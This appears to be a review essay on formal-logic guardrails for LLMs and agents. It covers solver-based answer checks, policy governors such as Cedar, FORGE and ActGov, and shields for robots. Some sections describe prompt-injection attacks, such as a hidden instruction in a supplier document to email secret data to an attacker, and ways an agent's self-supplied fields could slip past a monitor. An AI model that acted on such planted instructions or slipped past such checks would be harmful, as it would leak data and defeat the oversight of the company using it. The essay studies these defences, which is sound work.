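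An and colleagues give a harder example. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot answers that this is not enough. The low-season fee is 75% of the regular $50. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors may also pay up to half of the final fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but using credits caps the discount at 25%. Tax adds 10%.

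| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount and processing fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| What the visitor spends before tax | $32.50 | $23.13 in cash, $9.00 on credits |
| Total with tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The solver found the case with 15 credits, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, both accepted the chatbot's answer. But the verdict was only "Satisfiable", because the question did not mention credits. A human clerk would call the answer wrong because the visitor can buy credits, but the formulas represent the credits as an unknown fact about the visitor rather than as a choice.

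A "Valid" verdict covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the claim may be judged "Valid". The same documentation explains that the product returns findings but doesn't block answers. It becomes a logic governor only if the customer's own software withholds every answer that isn't "Valid".

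### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". AWS did not explain the figure in the announcement, but the research behind the product suggests it means something very different from recognising 99 out of 100 correct answers, which is how most readers would probably understand it.

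Bayless and colleagues report more than 99% "soundness". In logic, a sound checker never approves anything that breaks the formula it was given. An and colleagues use the word for a measured rate:

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong approvals}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

The test ran the product three times on each of 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents, for a total of 1,689 decisions. The product approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrongly. Its soundness, the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, was therefore 99.4%. But it approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. Approving everything would have given 67% accuracy, and approving nothing would have given 33% accuracy and 100% soundness.

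The comparison with other methods is also closer than the soundness figures suggest:

| Method | Soundness | Correct answers approved | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| The same with one translation instead of three | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| LINC | 99.9% | 6.6% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 7.3% |

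Claude Sonnet 4.5, without a solver, approved almost four times as many correct answers as AWS's product. Of its approvals, 7.3% were wrong, compared with 5.6% of the product's, but the product made only ten wrong approvals, so the difference could be chance. LINC made one wrong approval but gave no verdict in 696 of the 1,689 cases. Much of the product's high soundness therefore comes from approving so few answers.

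An and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that a company with thousands of conversations a day wants to know how likely any one of them is to end in a wrong approval, and can revise unapproved answers or pass them to an employee. This is reasonable where a wrong promise is expensive. However, that likelihood depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. The checker approved 1.8% of the incorrect answers in the test. If a chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day and 5% are incorrect, the checker would approve about nine of the incorrect ones.

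Some answers that the checker rejects can pass after revision. On policies from six businesses, an LLM that used the solver's feedback to rewrite its rejected answers raised the share judged "Valid" from 9% to 46% in three rounds. That share includes any wrong answers the checker approved, and each rewrite is another chance for a mistranslated answer to pass.

The LLM generated the policy models in the main test without human corrections. In a smaller test on Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human work reduced wrong approvals from 2 of 13 approvals to 0 of 20 and raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. With only 20 approvals, the true error rate could plausibly still be as high as 14%. An and colleagues also held out only a third of the tests, so the other two thirds may have influenced the corrections.

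These errors come from the formulas, which LLMs write and can get wrong. If the formulas are right, the solver's proof is a logical guarantee, but the company gets only a statistical guarantee for the system as a whole. The check also adds a delay of 5 to 15 seconds per answer.

A formula provides an even weaker guarantee if no solver evaluates it. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) used AWS's tool to turn accounting rules into formulas, but put them in a financial agent's prompt. This raised the share of factually correct answers by 4.3 percentage points, to 94.7%. The gain is useful, but rules in a prompt only shift the model's probabilities, whatever notation they are in.

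### A loop that returns only valid answers

AWS's product can reject an answer but can't supply a better one. For some problems a solver can do both. Kong and colleagues propose a general design for problems with hard constraints, answers that are easy to check and costly violations, such as scheduling and product configuration. The design is a loop:

1. A neural network proposes an answer.
2. A checker tests it against every constraint and returns it to the user if it passes.
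3. If it fails, the checker lists the violations, such as two 5s in the third row of a Sudoku, and the network tries again with this list as additional input.
4. After a fixed number of failures, a conventional solver takes over. It finds a valid answer or proves that none exists.

Kong and colleagues prove that no answer from this loop breaks the constraints, however bad the network is. Every answer either passes the checker, which accepts only valid answers, or comes from the solver, which produces only valid answers.

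The proof depends on the constraints being right and on the system having read the problem correctly. If a network that reads photographs of puzzles mistakes a 3 for an 8, the loop may return a correct solution to a different puzzle. The solver may also fail to finish in time on hard industrial problems, in which case Kong and colleagues fall back on a safe standard answer.

The main test is Sudoku, for which the neural network looks unnecessary. Tdoku, a fast conventional solver, takes about 0.042 milliseconds on the hardest puzzles, while a single pass through a neural network takes around 10 milliseconds, so the "fast path" through the network is more than 200 times slower than the fallback. A company should run the solver directly if the puzzle is already in digital form.

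The loop makes more sense when the solver is slow or the input is a photograph or ordinary English. Kong and colleagues cite work on delivery routes with time windows, in which 38.22% of a network's routes were infeasible. A later system reduced this to 0.03% with ten rounds of checking and refinement. Eliminating the remaining infeasible routes would require the loop's last step, a complete solver.

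Many developers instead let an LLM decide when to call a solver. Kong and colleagues argue that this loses the guarantee, because the model may answer without calling the solver, send it the wrong problem or ignore its result. Software outside the model can prevent skipped calls and ignored results by running the check every time and treating the result as final. A wrong formula would still pass through their loop unnoticed, so the proof does not protect against bad translation.

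### Will larger networks make the solver unnecessary?

Kong and colleagues think the strongest objection is that scale will solve the problem. General-purpose networks with enough data did better at protein folding and programming than the hand-written rules researchers once thought necessary. A large enough network might likewise learn to satisfy constraints without outside help.

Their reply begins with Sudoku results. The network SATNet solved 98.3% of puzzles like those it had trained on, which had 31 to 42 digits filled in, but only 3.2% of harder puzzles with 17 to 34. The rules were the same, so SATNet had evidently learned something that worked only on familiar puzzles. AKOrN, the best purely neural system that Kong and colleagues found, solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles by making 4,096 attempts at each and choosing among them. A system that used a network only to read the digits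 and left the rules to a solver made no violations after 25 training examples. This comparison is uneven, though, because people had given that system the rules.

For LLMs, they cite GPT-5's score of 33% on Sudoku-Bench. Sakana AI designed this benchmark around puzzles with unusual extra rules, which models cannot have seen elsewhere. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest still listed GPT-5 High as the leader on the benchmark's full-size grids, with 25.7%. The 33% score is higher because it also includes smaller grids. Neither number is good evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

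Specialised networks have improved quickly while staying small. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an older LLM with 671 billion parameters, solved none of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard standard puzzles. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) reached over 99% on the same collection with a network that repeatedly updates its internal state until it settles. Adding parameters apparently mattered less here than running a suitable network for longer.

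Kong and colleagues also say their position would be refuted if a purely neural system violated the constraints in under 1% of cases on a benchmark that was fixed in advance and differed from its training data. The system may not use a solver or a constraint checker, and its designers may not build the constraints into the network.

The closest clear attempt comes from Google. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) trained a 160,000-parameter network of identical cells, each connected only to its immediate neighbours on the grid. It solved 98.5% of the harder puzzles, compared with 89.5% for AKOrN, by making 2,048 parallel attempts per puzzle and choosing the one with the highest confidence. A single attempt succeeded 66.1% of the time. The 1.5% error rate narrowly misses the target, but it refutes one of Kong and colleagues' more specific claims,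 that neural systems without a checker have violation rates above 10% when the puzzles change.

*The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, November 2026) describes a system that solved all 422,786 test puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme. The system learned from 1,000 solved puzzles which combinations of digits never occur. While it works on a new puzzle, each violated prohibition exerts a growing pressure until one of the digits involved changes, so the system cannot settle on a grid that breaks a prohibition it has learned. It seems to fall between Kong and colleagues' categories, because nobody wrote the rules of Sudoku into it, but it applies explicit constraints as it runs, much as a solver would.

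Both Sudoku-Extreme results also measure performance on difficult puzzles, not on puzzles that differ from the training ones. Nobody has met the refutation test yet, but the remaining gap is small and will probably close soon.

However, passing the test would show little. Kong and colleagues' better argument is that an average accuracy, however high, does not show whether a particular answer is valid. They add that a Sudoku check takes less than a millionth of a second, so it is worth running even on the answers of a nearly perfect network. This argument from speed is convincing, but it supports having a checker more than having a solver.

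Their theoretical argument is weaker. They cite a proof that neural networks must give wrong outputs for some inputs, but the proof doesn't show how common those inputs are. Yuan's argument from softmax doesn't show this either.

### Proving the parts of an argument

A solver can check a Sudoku completely because the whole problem is already formal. An argument in English has to be translated into logic first, and one mistranslated sentence can make it impossible to prove anything. Canoğlu and Qara therefore have the prover check each step of an argument separately and keep whatever it can prove.

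An LLM writes its argument as a list of steps, each with the premises or earlier steps that support it, and concludes that a given statement is true, false or uncertain. The software translates each step separately and gives it to a theorem prover. It discards steps that the prover can't derive from their stated support. If the LLM answered "uncertain", the prover tries to derive the statement, and then its negation, from the premises and the remaining steps. If the LLM answered "true" or "false", the software keeps that answer.

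Canoğlu and Qara tested five LLMs, mostly small, fast models such as GPT-5 Nano. These are the average accuracies on three collections of about 200 problems each:

| Method | FOLIO | ProverQA | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM reasoning in text | 80.9% | 65.0% | 87.0% |
| LINC | 78.0% | 64.8% | 96.4% |
| Logic-LM | 83.1% | 73.9% | 81.6% |
| Translating the whole problem | 77.5% | 71.5% | 97.2% |
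| Checking step by step | 88.4% | 78.8% | 96.8% |

Translating everything at once works very well on ProofWriter, whose sentences are synthetic and regular. On FOLIO, which experts wrote in more natural language, the same method does worse than an LLM that reasons only in text. Checking step by step works best on FOLIO and ProverQA, the two harder collections.

The method works because these LLMs tended to stop too early rather than reason badly. The prover accepted 93% of their steps, and when they misjudged a true or false statement, they had almost always answered "uncertain". The prover's second attempt corrected 326 wrong answers and made 19 correct ones wrong. Most of the improvement came from trying again with only the original premises, but including the proven steps helped further on the two harder collections.

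In 41 of the 52 cases where the prover gave a wrong answer, the translated premises contradicted each other, for instance because "either A or B" was translated as allowing both. The prover could then derive any statement, including a wrong answer. Checking the premises for consistency before each proof, as AWS's product does, should catch many of these cases.

The gain in accuracy comes with a weaker guarantee, because most final answers are the LLM's own unproven "true" or "false". The share of steps the prover accepts still helps predict whether these answers are right. On FOLIO, the LLMs' original conclusions were right 87.4% of the time when the prover accepted every step and 78.5% when it accepted only some. A company could use this share to decide which answers an employee should review, but it should not tell customers that these answers are proven.

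### When a solver still helps a strong model

A solver helps most when a problem states all its conditions explicitly and has many combinations to search. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, tested this on logic puzzles that involve working out, for example, who lives in which house and owns which pet. With six houses and six features, there are 720 ways to arrange each feature, or about 140 million billion combinations in total. GPT-4o solved 28.2% of the puzzles by reasoning in text, and 71.7% when it translated them sentence by sentence into a program for a solver.

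GPT-4o's accuracy on arguments built from everyday scientific facts fell from 81.8% to 27.4% when it had to translate them into the logic language Prolog for a solver. These arguments are short but rely on unstated facts. An LLM fills these in implicitly, but a solver can use only what someone has written down.

Current models are far ahead of GPT-4o and can search through many more combinations in a long chain of reasoning, so a solver's advantage on puzzles has surely shrunk. It was still large for the reasoning models of 2025. Wizwand's *Constraint Satisfaction on SudokuBench* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 10.3% alone and 74.7% with a solver, and DeepSeek-V3 at only 21.7% with one. A solver would normally find the answer to a correctly stated puzzle, so most of the remaining failures were probably errors in translating the puzzle into the solver's input.

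In *SAT-RL* (October 2026), Sun and Meel still described LLMs as struggling when many constraints interact. They trained models to call a solver over several turns, rewarded them for using it well, and report substantial improvements on logic problems both like and unlike those in the training data. This is a sensible way to get better answers, but it doesn't guarantee correct ones, because the model still decides what to send to the solver.

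The refund rule needs no search, and any strong model can apply it correctly almost every time, so a formal check only rules out the rare errors. Larger policies can contain too many rules for an employee or an LLM to go through all the ways they interact. AWS's software, for example, turned one 274-page document into 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables. A solver can prove that no interaction between the rules leads to a forbidden result, provided that the formulas are right and it finishes within the time limit.

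## Checking an agent's actions before they run

A checker for answers can stop the message "we can pay your $80 refund now" from reaching a customer, but it doesn't stop the agent from paying the $80. To prevent the payment, the software that carries out the model's requests has to check each request against the rules before running it.

### The path of one refund request

Suppose the agent tries to refund $80 for order 1042, and no manager has approved this. A governor handles the request in five steps:

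1. The model writes `refund(order=1042, amount=80)`.
2. A gateway in front of the payment system intercepts the request. The payment system accepts requests from nowhere else.
3. The governor gathers the facts that the rule mentions. It reads the amount from the request and looks up the approval in the company's database.
4. It evaluates the formula. The amount is above 50 and *approved* is false, so the request breaks the rule.
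5. It refuses the request and returns the reason, for instance that refunds above $50 need a manager's approval. It could also hold the request until a manager decides. If the request had satisfied the rule, the governor would have let it through.

The reliability of the check depends largely on where each fact comes from. The model can safely supply the amount, because the payment system will pay exactly the amount in the request. Approval happens outside the request, so the model may be wrong about it or rely on an email that falsely claims it was given. If the model filled in a field such as `approved=true`, the governor could apply its rule correctly and still allow a payment that nobody had approved.

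AWS has sold a governor of this kind since March 2026, when it announced that *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*. Administrators write rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access rules. The gateway refuses a request unless at least one "permit" rule applies to it and no "forbid" rule does. It also gives the model a list of tools that leaves out any the rules would always forbid.

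The AWS post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* includes a rule that gives bulk discounts to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The rule reads the customer's status from a signed login token, which the model can't alter, and the number of items from the model's request. Another rule in the post forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but it reads that date from the model's request too. If the model wrote the wrong date, the policy check could apply the rule correctly and still allow a refund for an old order, unless the payment tool looked up the date itself.

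These checks take very little time. Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, and AWS says in *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* that developers typically see decisions in under a millisecond. A bug in the program that evaluates the rules could undermine all of them, so Cedar's developers wrote a formal model of that program and proved safety properties about it. Hicks writes in *Cedar* that they then run millions of automated tests to confirm that the program agrees with the model.

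### Handing the decision to a person

Many existing systems rely on a person for the final decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use. Fifteen ask the user to approve individual actions, and none relies on an LLM alone to judge whether an action is safe. Fourteen let users specify policies, but many of these policies are plain-English text files that the model itself interprets, so fewer than fourteen have a logic governor.

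Human approval works poorly when there are too many requests. Wang and colleagues describe how a single programming task can trigger dozens of prompts, and compare this with browser security warnings, which users dismissed more than 90% of the time. An "always allow" button stops the prompts by removing the check. A formula can reduce the number of requests a person must review by deciding the clear cases. Under the refund rule, a manager sees only requests above $50. The manager also needs to see the order record, since the agent's summary may contain the same mistake as its request.

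### How many business rules a governor can enforce

Hong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how many of a company's rules such checks can cover. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents. In 85% of them, the agent was given either no rules (49 benchmarks) or only general goals (19), such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Nobody can write a formula for the kind of rule implied by one benchmark, which expected the agent to refuse a question about whether a sales lead was qualified, for privacy reasons, but to answer a nearly identical one.

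Only seven benchmarks had rules precise enough to check, and in two of those the rules applied only to single tasks. The other five all tested agents with a narrow job. Hong and colleagues chose two of these five: τ²-Bench, in which the agent serves airline customers, and CAR-bench, in which it is a voice assistant in a car. They added MedAgentBench, in which the agent handles medical records, and had LLMs write a policy for it because it had none.

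They then checked whether ordinary program code could enforce each rule. It could enforce 42 of 51 rules for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical records, or 74% overall. Of these 93 rules, 88 (95%) needed only simple checks. About two thirds only required comparing the request with the records, such as checking whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. For others, the software had to ask the user for confirmation, restrict the form of the output or send a fixed message. Only five rules required the governor to track the order of actions or the flow of information.

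The rules that code could not enforce were of four kinds:

- **Style.** A medical assistant should remain neutral, for example.
- **No invented information.** The airline agent may tell customers only what they or its tools have supplied.
- **Procedure.** The agent should ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip. This happens in conversation, where a check on tool requests has no effect.
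- **Common sense.** The agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and somebody has to judge what counts as asking.

A company can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this, but the rule would also block compensation for a customer who wrote "I want my money back for the delay". For a strict procedure, they suggest splitting the work among several agents that run in a fixed order.

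They finally ran the agents with and without the checks. In both cases the prompt contained the full policy.

| Test | Model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Tasks solved, no checks | Tasks solved, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
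| MedAgentBench, user tries to cause a violation | GPT-5 | 62% | – | – |

With the checks, violations necessarily fell to zero in every row, because the checks refuse every request that breaks one of their rules. The zero covers only the rules that the researchers turned into code. For the medical records, that was 23 of 57, partly because others required expert knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. CAR-bench has its own score for obeying the whole policy, which relies partly on an LLM as judge. It rose from 0.83 to 0.97, so by that score some runs still broke the policy.

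Measured task success rose in every comparison, which is encouraging because people often object that guardrails make agents less useful. The increases on τ²-Bench could be due to chance, since it has only 50 tasks, but those on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench were statistically significant. Hong and colleagues think success rose because a refusal with a reason lets the agent try something else instead of finishing the task wrongly.

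The check that a ticket belongs to the customer is questionable because it compares the ticket's owner with a user ID that the agent supplies. An agent that had looked up the ticket could copy the owner's ID into its request and pass the check. It would be better to take the ID from the customer's login, as AWS does with its signed token.

The 74% figure is probably a fair guide to agents with a narrow job and a written policy. It is of little use for judging general assistants, because none of the benchmarks had a general set of checkable rules for them.

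### What a monitor can enforce by watching and stopping

Some rules are beyond any monitor of this kind, however precisely a company states them. As Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), a monitor that can only watch a program's actions and halt it can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. In this theory, a run is a sequence of actions that may go on forever, and a policy $P$ is a set of permitted runs. $P$ is a safety property if every forbidden run $\sigma$ goes wrong at some definite point, after which no continuation $\tau$ can put it right:

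$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \tau:\; \sigma_{1 \ldots i}\,\tau \notin P$$

Here $\sigma_{1 \ldots i}$ is the first $i$ actions of the run. "No refund above $50 without approval" is a safety property because the violation happens at the moment of an unapproved payment. The monitor can halt the agent just before that payment.

"Every approved refund is eventually paid" is not a safety property. The agent could still pay however long the customer has waited, so a monitor can never establish that the rule has been broken. Halting the agent would stop it from paying the refund at all. A five-day deadline makes a violation definite, but the monitor still can't prevent it, because it can only block actions and the violation occurs when five days pass without a payment.

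A monitor with more powers can enforce more rules. One such monitor, called an edit automaton, can suppress single actions and insert others. A governor that refuses one request and lets the agent continue is already suppressing single actions. The rule that every payment must eventually have an entry in the accounts is not a safety property, but an edit automaton can enforce it by holding the payment back until the agent writes the entry, or by writing the entry itself.

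Schneider's result also requires the sequence of actions to be enough to determine whether a run complies (Basin, 2012), and confidentiality rules don't meet this requirement. Whether an email leaks a secret file depends on whether the email would have been different if the file had been different, which a monitor can't determine from a single run. Information-flow tracking avoids the problem by enforcing a stricter rule. The monitor labels everything the file may have influenced and blocks it from leaving the company. This rule is a safety property, but it also blocks emails that contain nothing secret.

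### Rules about earlier actions

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so two $40 refunds for the same order would both pass the $50 rule. If the company counts them as one $80 refund, the governor needs a record of the earlier payment. AWS's Dogwood extends Cedar with rules about an agent's previous actions, such as a running total, a maximum number of calls or an approval within the last hour.

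Rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions can be wrong in new ways. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a rule that caps total transfers at $5,000. If an agent requests three $2,000 transfers at the same time, a rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because the total is still zero when each request arrives. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, and the governor then refuses the third.

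The history also has to cover the right period. Dogwood keeps a separate history for each session, which the calling software identifies, and a new session starts with an empty history, according to AWS's documentation of *Temporal policies*. If each chat is a session, a customer could get $40 in one chat and another $40 in the next. A company could avoid this by storing the total in the order record and having the governor read it there. Dogwood doesn't yet support rules about what must eventually happen, but they are on its roadmap, according to InfoQ.

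Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a governor called FORGE that also records which events may have influenced which others. It stores messages, tool requests and results in a graph. If the agent might have used one event to produce another, the graph has a link between them. The policies are in Datalog, a logic language for databases in which evaluation always finishes. Two of the rules for preventing leaks are:

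$$\text{DependsOn}(e, e') \land \text{Tainted}(e') \rightarrow \text{Tainted}(e)$$

$$\text{ExternalSend}(a) \land \text{Tainted}(a) \land \text{HasSecret}(a) \rightarrow \text{Deny}(a)$$

The first rule passes the label "tainted" from an event to everything that depends on it, over any number of steps. Suppose an agent has to summarise a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction to email internal data to an attacker. The agent reads the document, then a secret file, and then tries to email an outside address. The email depends on both, so it carries the labels of both, and FORGE blocks it without having to recognise the hidden instruction as an attack.

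In a small test of this kind, GPT-4.1-mini sent top-secret plans to the attacker in all five trials, even though its prompt warned it against leaks. FORGE prevented this every time. In another test, five agents worked together on questions about the side effects of drugs and needed approval before they could use a government database. They made 40 unapproved accesses in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it, and they answered every question correctly either way. FORGE raised the average trial time from 59 to 67 seconds because agents had to request approval after a refusal. The check itself took a median of 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor with 32 agents running at once.

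Palumbo and colleagues also repeated part of Hong and colleagues' experiment with newer models. On τ²-Bench's airline tasks, the average success rate of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks in which FORGE blocked an action, where success rose by 31.1 percentage points. This supports the idea that a refusal helps the agent correct its mistake. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, but Gemini's fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

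The results were much less favourable on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the emails, web pages and files an agent reads. All the agents in this table used GPT-4o and saw the user's original request again after each set of tool results:

| Additional defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
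| LLM chooses the permitted tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with an information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with a provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The information-flow policy forbids important actions once the agent has read anything untrusted. Nobody can tell which parts of its input an LLM used, so FORGE treats all of it as used, and reading a single web page can block the rest of the task. The provenance policy checks each action separately for whether the user requested the effect and where details such as the recipient came from. The agent completes nearly twice as many tasks under this policy as under the information-flow policy, but still about a quarter fewer than without FORGE.

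The difference from the airline tasks probably comes from the rules. An airline's rule against refunding a flown ticket blocks only refunds the airline wants to block, but a rule against acting on untrusted text also blocks useful work, because people often ask an agent to do what an email says.

Most of FORGE's remaining failures on AgentDojo were attempts that it had blocked but the benchmark still counted as successful. Excluding these, 0.2% of attacks succeeded under the provenance policy, and they affected the agent's final message to the user, which FORGE did not check. For the actions FORGE checks, the guarantee holds as long as every relevant action passes through the monitor and the graph is accurate.

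### Testing the policy before anyone relies on it

Mistakes in a policy become harder to spot as the number of rules grows. Since the rules are formulas, a solver can look for some of these mistakes before deployment. For Cedar, AWS's software finds rules that can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member. It also finds conflicts between rules. In one example, a rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Forbid rules always override permit rules, so gold customers would get no refunds under $100.

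The same analysis can compare two versions of a policy. In an AWS example, a bulk discount excludes limited-edition products. An administrator then limits the exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. The solver reports that the new version is more permissive, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items, for instance, now gets the discount.

Such an analysis can't detect a rule that is consistent but differs from what the company meant. For example, in AWS's guide *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the formula permits only amounts below 500, so the governor would block a refund of exactly $500. The analysis doesn't work on Dogwood's rules about earlier actions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

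Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, use a solver to prove that a policy preserves certain invariants, which are statements that must hold whatever the agent does. One invariant is that no outbound action may originate from planted text. ActGov first reduces each request and its context to a record $r$ with a fixed set of fields, such as whether the task permits this tool and whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted page. Each field has only a few possible values. The solver then searches for a record and a decision $v$ that fit the policy but break an invariant:

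$$\exists\, r, v:\; \text{Policy}(r, v) \,\land\, \lnot\,\text{Invariant}(r, v)$$

An LLM drafts the rules from descriptions of the tools, ordinary tasks and earlier attacks. A solver then searches for a counterexample, which is a record that exposes a flaw in the rules. If it finds one, the LLM revises the rules. Once the solver finds none and an administrator has reviewed the rules, the policy is final. The solver isn't needed while the agent runs, because evaluating the finished rules is quick.

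The proof covers the decision for each record but not whether the record is true. Ordinary code fills in some fields, but an LLM fills in those that require understanding text, such as the origin of an argument. If the LLM classifies an attacker's account number as the user's choice, the policy may permit the wrong payment even though it is applied correctly. Filling in these fields is a much smaller task than judging the whole action, which leaves the LLM less room for error, but only tests can show how well ActGov stops attacks.

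Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a similar benchmark in which the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. These are the results with the model DeepSeek-v4-pro:

| Tested on | Source of the policy | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No policy | 6.1% | 87.8% |
| AgentDojo | AgentDojo | 0% | 75.5% |
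| AgentDojo | AgentDyn | 0% | 22.4% |
| AgentDyn | No policy | 8.6% | 76.7% |
| AgentDyn | AgentDyn | 0.7% | 60.0% |
| AgentDyn | AgentDojo | 0% | 10.0% |

The AgentDojo test included a few hundred attacks, so by the 3/n rule, zero successful attacks is still compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 1%. The policies also work only on the kinds of tasks they were developed for. On unfamiliar tasks, ActGov blocked every attack but also most of the legitimate work, so a company that adds new tools to its agent would have to develop the policy again.

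Human review seems to matter as well. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, gave the LLM half the training data and allowed fewer rounds of revision, the agent completed 53.3% of the AgentDyn tasks instead of 60.0%. When weaker LLMs wrote the rules, it completed only about 30%. The share of successful attacks stayed below 1% in all cases, so worse policies mainly made the agent less useful.

### Replacing an unsafe action instead of refusing it

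If a governor refuses a refund, the money stays where it is and nothing gets worse. But a robot in the middle of a jump can't safely do nothing, so its governor needs a safe alternative to the action it blocks. Lui Sha and colleagues addressed this problem in the 1990s with the Simplex architecture, in which a sophisticated controller runs a machine for as long as a much simpler controller could still bring it back to safety. When the machine gets close to that limit, the simple controller takes over. Engineers then have to verify only the simple controller and the rule for switching, however complicated the other controller is.

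*SafeTap*, a paper by Rodríguez and Sánchez at the 2026 KR conference on knowledge representation, applies a related idea to a simulated four-legged robot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates a command such as "trot slowly and turn left" into 17 bits, which encode the robot's gait, its speed on a scale from 0 to 15, and other details. A component called a shield receives these bits and readings of the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind and battery. It passes safe actions on unchanged and replaces unsafe ones. For example, the speed may not exceed 3 on slippery ground.

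A program builds the shield in advance by treating the problem as a game between the shield and the environment. The environment may make any move that the specification allows, and the shield must always have a reply that keeps to the rules. If such a strategy exists, the program stores it as a table of states and replies, so the robot only has to look up a reply at each step. The shield chooses actions rather than just blocking them, so it can also enforce some rules about what must eventually happen, such as requiring the robot to return to a walk after a disturbance.

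Rodríguez and Sánchez tested four versions of the robot in 120 runs each, with 1,000 steps per run. Without the shield, there were 495 violations when a person gave the commands and 560 when an LLM planned the route. With the shield there were none, but this again follows from its construction, so the overhead is more informative. The shield took 0.095 of the 20 milliseconds available per step. In a separate test with odd commands such as "Let's dance like a kangaroo", it reduced the robot's average speed by about a third, from 10.95 to 7.08.

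When a second LLM explained each correction to the planner, the planner repeated unsafe proposals 59% less often. The explanations make the robot's behaviour smoother, but the guarantee doesn't depend on them.

All of this took place in simulation. The reported 3.6 milliseconds for each translation by Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far shorter than a call to a hosted LLM normally takes, so on a real robot the translation would probably cause more delay than the shield. One assumption behind the shield's proof is that the slope changes by at most two units per step, and the simulator generated slopes with exactly that limit. The proof does not cover larger changes, such as when a robot walks off a kerb.

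## Why natural-language meaning is hard to define exactly

The formulas behind a shield, governor or checker usually start as rules in English, so somebody has to decide which formula each rule stands for. For the easiest rules, the author only has to choose between two exact formulas, but for the hardest, no formula that anyone could write today would settle every future case correctly.

### One manager or several

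"A manager must approve every refund" can mean that one manager approves all refunds, or that each refund needs approval from some manager:

$$\exists m\,\big(\text{manager}(m) \land \forall r\,(\text{refund}(r) \rightarrow \text{approves}(m,r))\big)$$

$$\forall r\,\big(\text{refund}(r) \rightarrow \exists m\,(\text{manager}(m) \land \text{approves}(m,r))\big)$$

If Ana approves only refund 17 and Ben approves only refund 18, the second formula is true and the first is false. Logicians call this a scope ambiguity, because the readings differ in whether "a" or "every" applies to the rest of the sentence. The word "must" adds more readings. The company may require a single approver, whoever it is, or it may have a particular person in mind, such as the head of finance.

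Montague's method can produce both formulas, as with the Swedes and their king. A solver can then find a case on which they differ, such as the one with Ana and Ben, and an engineer can ask the author of the rule whether that case is acceptable. Logic can't determine which reading the author meant, but there are only a few readings and each is exact, so this difficulty is less serious than the others.

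### How late is very late?

Suppose a shop promises a refund to customers whose parcels arrive very late. An engineer could formalise "very late" as delay > 7 or delay > 14, in days, and the wording gives no reason to choose one over the other. The phrase is vague, meaning it has borderline cases.

Looking harder for the right number doesn't help, as the ancient paradox of the heap shows. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, starts from a heap of a million grains of sand. It seems obvious that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else:

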